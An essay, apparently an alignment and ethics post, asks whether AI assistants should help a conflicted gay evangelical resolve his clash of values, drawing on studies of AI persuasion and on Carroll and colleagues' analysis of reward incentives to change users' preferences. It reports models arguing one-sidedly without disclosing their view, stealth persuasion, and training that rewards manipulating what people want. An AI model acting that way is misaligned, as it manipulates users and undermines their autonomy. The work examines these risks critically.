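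The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

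Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later. The shift in attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who had talked to an AI system, and from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4 among those who had talked to a human. Temporary persuasion could be worse for Joe than none, because he might leave his church while he was convinced and then believe in damnation again a few months later.

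Those experiments concerned policies and donations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined moral judgements, which are somewhat closer to values but still much easier to change than a faith someone has organised his life around. As Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) summarise the experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

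An assistant may have little influence on a person's views unless it argues openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income when the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In a ballot on the question, these shifts would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

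The hidden persuasion probably did so little because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40 per cent of the people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Joe would bring up his conflict himself, perhaps every week. A smaller test in the same study is closer to his situation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced or a favourable view of it. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a slanted adviser can have some effect when the user chooses or agrees to talk about the subject.

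Tiberius's condition about relationships is harder for an assistant to meet. A friend who wants Joe to leave his church will usually say so, and Joe can take that into account. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested whether AI models are as open. They made six models choose a side on 220 questions with no agreed answer, including moral dilemmas. In fresh conversations, a user said which side they leaned towards and asked for help thinking it through. The share of replies that criticised the user's position one-sidedly was 46 per cent when the user leaned away from the model's side, compared with 16 per cent when the user leaned towards it. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85 per cent did not disclose that the model held a view.

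The models also differed widely. On public policy, three mostly followed the user's lean, one argued for its own side and two usually declined to give a verdict. On moral dilemmas, all of them pushed their own view harder. A model that followed Joe's lean would encourage celibacy on Sunday morning and dating on Friday night, while another might steer him towards the same choice both times. Joe couldn't easily tell which kind he had, and his choice of app could affect the advice he got as much as his values did.

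An assistant does better on skill. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people rated the AI system more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. But a manner that helps a trustworthy adviser say something painful also helps an untrustworthy one. And an assistant doesn't share Joe's life, so if he loses his congregation by following its advice, it doesn't have to live with the loss.

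People seem to hold more intrusive help to a higher standard. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people a choice of AI advisers for dilemmas between values. People refused all the advisers 12 per cent of the time when choosing whom to consult, and 38 per cent of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were imaginary, but the pattern matches Tiberius's view that the conditions for helping become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive.

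The condition about knowledge may be the biggest obstacle. An assistant would have to tell whether a man is torn between his values, rather than tempted or frightened, and then predict how he would live after a change he hasn't made. Joe's friends face the same difficulty, but they have watched him for years, and they can see his face when he talks about his church.

### Why satisfying preferences can mean changing them

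All four conditions assume that the helper is trying to do Joe good. But developers train assistants to earn high scores, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can reward an assistant for changing what people want.

Standard training assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It doesn't specify which state's reward function should be used to evaluate each action.

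In the simplest example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He hates them at first, so he scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system keeps showing him theories and adds up his reactions as they occur, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If leaving him alone scores 0, the best policy for a system that plans for three steps or more is to convert him, even though nobody has told it to manipulate anyone.

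Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible reward functions, where the person can't return to the old one. If the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change them. Planning over a shorter period doesn't always help, because some influence is rewarded immediately. For example, clickbait gets attention right away but reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it even when a system that plans further ahead might not.

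The invented numbers for Joe, 10 for his faith and 8 for his love life, have the same structure. If he is celibate and stops valuing romance, his score rises from 10 − 8 = 2 to 10. An assistant rewarded with this score every year would gain 8 points a year by talking him out of wanting a partner, even if the first conversations were miserable. If he had a partner, it could gain 10 points a year by talking him out of his faith, since his score would rise from 8 − 10 = −2 to 8.

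We can't judge from the numbers alone whether such a change is good. Carroll and colleagues note that the conspiracy example can seem harmless or even desirable with the same mathematics and a different story. A drop of 100 followed by steady gains could describe a man losing touch with reality or a man getting over a painful fear. If Joe's values changed, his church might see one of these and his gay friends the other.

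Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person should judge. Applied to Joe, they work roughly as follows:

| What the system maximises | Problem for Joe |
|---|---|
| His satisfaction at each moment, by his values then | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| His final verdict on everything that happened | Rewards winning him over by the end, by any means |
| Satisfaction by the values he has now | Can hold him to beliefs he would have outgrown |
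| Satisfaction by the values he would have had without the system | Gives up on helping him improve on that path, and may still influence him |
| His satisfaction at each moment, but only if his values develop as they would have anyway | May leave the system little to do |
| His next reaction only | Can still reward influence that works immediately |
| Satisfaction by one chosen version of him | Someone must choose the version |
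| An outcome that no version of him finds worse than inaction | May rule out everything except inaction |

Extrapolated volition follows the rule that relies on one chosen version of a person's values. According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training chatbots from human feedback resembles the rule based on a final verdict, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can earn a high rating by flattering the reader or hiding something. The comparison between chatbot training and the final-verdict rule is loose, since most ratings cover a single exchange rather than twenty years of someone's life.

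Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. They still hope for acceptable compromises, because people manage to help one another without a theory of which self should count. Tiberius's conditions are one attempt to describe how people do this, but applying those conditions takes judgement that nobody has turned into a training target.

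### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on the work of Carroll and colleagues. They argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so developers should govern it rather than try to eliminate it. They also think a single reward function is too simple, because people's preferences have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values. Joe may want company tonight, plan to finish a course, think of himself as an evangelical, and value tradition and kindness.

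In their proposal, the system estimates the person's well-being over time and tries to increase it, subject to constraints. The constraint that matters most for Joe is "inner coherence". At each step, a function D measures how far the layers recommend incompatible actions. The system adds up D over the whole period, perhaps giving later conflict less weight, and the total must stay below a tolerance, ε:

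D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who earns money to support their family but works so much that the family suffers. The remedy is to revise the practical goal so that it serves the deeper commitment again. This is good advice for Bob, and it is close to what Tiberius would tell him, since Bob would keep his value and find new ways to pursue it.

Joe's case shows what can go wrong. One measure that Kanwal and Tran suggest is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two layers would make the same choices equally often and 1 when they would never make the same choice. With invented percentages, it gives these results:

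| | Identity chooses celibacy | Short-term wants choose celibacy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe now | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| After his longing fades | 90% | 80% | 0.01 |
| After his faith fades | 20% | 10% | 0.01 |

An assistant could satisfy the measure equally well by weakening either side of the conflict. The last row could also describe a Joe whose faith is as strong as ever but who now believes that it allows him a partner. The measure can't distinguish this from losing his faith, though Tiberius would regard the two outcomes as very different. Defenders of ambivalence would add that a person may be right to stay divided when both sides of the conflict respond to something good.

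Kanwal and Tran could reply that coherence is a limit and not a goal, so a system gains nothing by reducing conflict once the total is below the tolerance. This protects people with mild conflicts. But if Joe's disagreement stays at 0.53 for ten years, the undiscounted total is 5.3. With a tolerance of 3, the assistant would have to make him less conflicted to stay within the limit. Kanwal and Tran describe the tolerance as a limit on conflict the system causes, but their formula also counts the conflict Joe had before he used it. Counting only the increase over what would have happened anyway would remove the pressure to reduce the conflict he already had.

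The measure could also miss his conflict. It compares layers, and if Joe values both his faith and a shared life as part of who he is, both belong to the identity layer. If that layer and his short-term wants are each split evenly between celibacy and a partner, the measured disagreement is zero. His conflict shows up only if we classify his wish for love as a short-term want, and that makes the wish look like a temptation.

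Other constraints in the proposal offer some protection:

- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the person's preferences may move away from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention. A tight limit would stop an assistant from talking Joe out of love, but also from helping him rethink damnation.
- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, at the end, doesn't wish things had gone differently. A Joe who had given up hope of love might pass this test.
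- Epistemic integrity forbids making factual errors worse. An assistant couldn't tell Joe that gay couples are always miserable. The constraint doesn't cover moral disagreement, and it is unclear how it would treat his belief in damnation.
- Empowerment tells the system to protect a person's future options when their preferences are uncertain or in conflict.

Empowerment suits Joe much better than coherence does, and the two can conflict. Kanwal and Tran don't say which should take priority. They present the proposal as a sketch and leave the layers, measures, tolerances and baseline for later work. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention would be wrong where existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. So before choosing the numbers, someone still has to answer Tiberius's question of whether a person's values are truly harmful.

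### Showing the conflict and leaving the choice to Joe

A more modest assistant would describe Joe's conflict and let him decide what to do. It could point out, for instance, that only one part of his church's teaching requires celibacy, and that prayer and friendship don't. Current models can present both sides. When Pradhan and colleagues asked for the best argument for a given side, all six models argued at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of the side they had picked themselves. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that ten models readily changed which values they favoured when given a different role. An assistant could therefore make the best case for each of Joe's possible lives in turn, which seems safer than asking it for balanced advice that its own view might influence.

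Talking to an AI can shift people's priorities even when it gives no advice. Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers whose values conflicted, such as someone choosing between taking a better job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. Three quarters of the participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or promote any value. The others read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

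Afterwards everyone rated how much they resembled people with various values. Compared with the readers, those who had talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal interests over relations with others, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The change came mainly from values such as achievement and power. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which they did without AI. People's ratings of the chatbot didn't predict how much their priorities changed, so a user's trust in an assistant is poor evidence that it hasn't changed their priorities.

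These people were advising strangers, and someone who has argued with himself for years may be harder to persuade. But if Bob talked over his promotion with a chatbot and accepted the job ten minutes later, he might be acting on priorities he wouldn't have the next day. An assistant could reduce this risk by giving him a written summary and suggesting that he decide another day. It could also ask him again after a week and show him both answers.

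Joe may want more than a summary. Park and colleagues let people choose among advisers that differed in whether they recommended the option the person's values seemed to favour and whether they reasoned from those values. The most common choice, made 40 per cent of the time, was an adviser that reasoned from the person's values but recommended the opposite option. The researchers inferred the favoured option from a short questionnaire about values, so the "opposite" option may sometimes have been what the person would have chosen anyway. Still, the result suggests that many people are willing to hear a challenge if it starts from what they care about. An AI system might therefore ask Joe what his faith says about loneliness rather than tell him that his faith is the problem. But a persuader could use the same method to lead him to a conclusion it had already chosen.

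In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) would let users choose the aims an assistant supports. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help them live by their higher goals, with "technocratic imposition". Consent largely answers the worry about paternalism. If Joe asks for help examining his belief in damnation, the assistant isn't intruding when it recommends books by theologians on both sides.

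Consent is harder to interpret when a person's values conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget this and order her a burger. Similarly, Joe might ask for help staying celibate on Sunday and for help finding a date on Friday. If the assistant treats the Sunday request as binding, it favors one of his values over the other. It would be fairer to ask him on several days before agreeing to any long-term plan, and to let him cancel the plan after a short delay, so that the decision reflects both values and not just the one he favors on a single evening.

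The assistant should be especially careful about acting for Joe. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, found that some people regretted sending AI-drafted messages to partners or others close to them, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study found no confirmed cases of people acting on value judgements that a chatbot had distorted. But its method could detect such harm only if users recognised it and said so, and someone whose values had shifted might never notice. If Joe decides to tell his pastor that he is leaving, he should probably write the letter himself.

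An assistant can also serve both values while a person is undecided. For Bob, this could mean moving meetings away from his daughter's matches. For Joe, it could mean helping him keep up his volunteering, find other gay Christians to talk to, and visit an accepting church without leaving his own. The assistant can do all this without knowing which life is better for either man. Such help would still influence Joe, but he would be learning from people and places he could judge for himself, not only from the assistant's arguments. Since delay has drawbacks too, the assistant should ask him now and then whether he still wants to wait.
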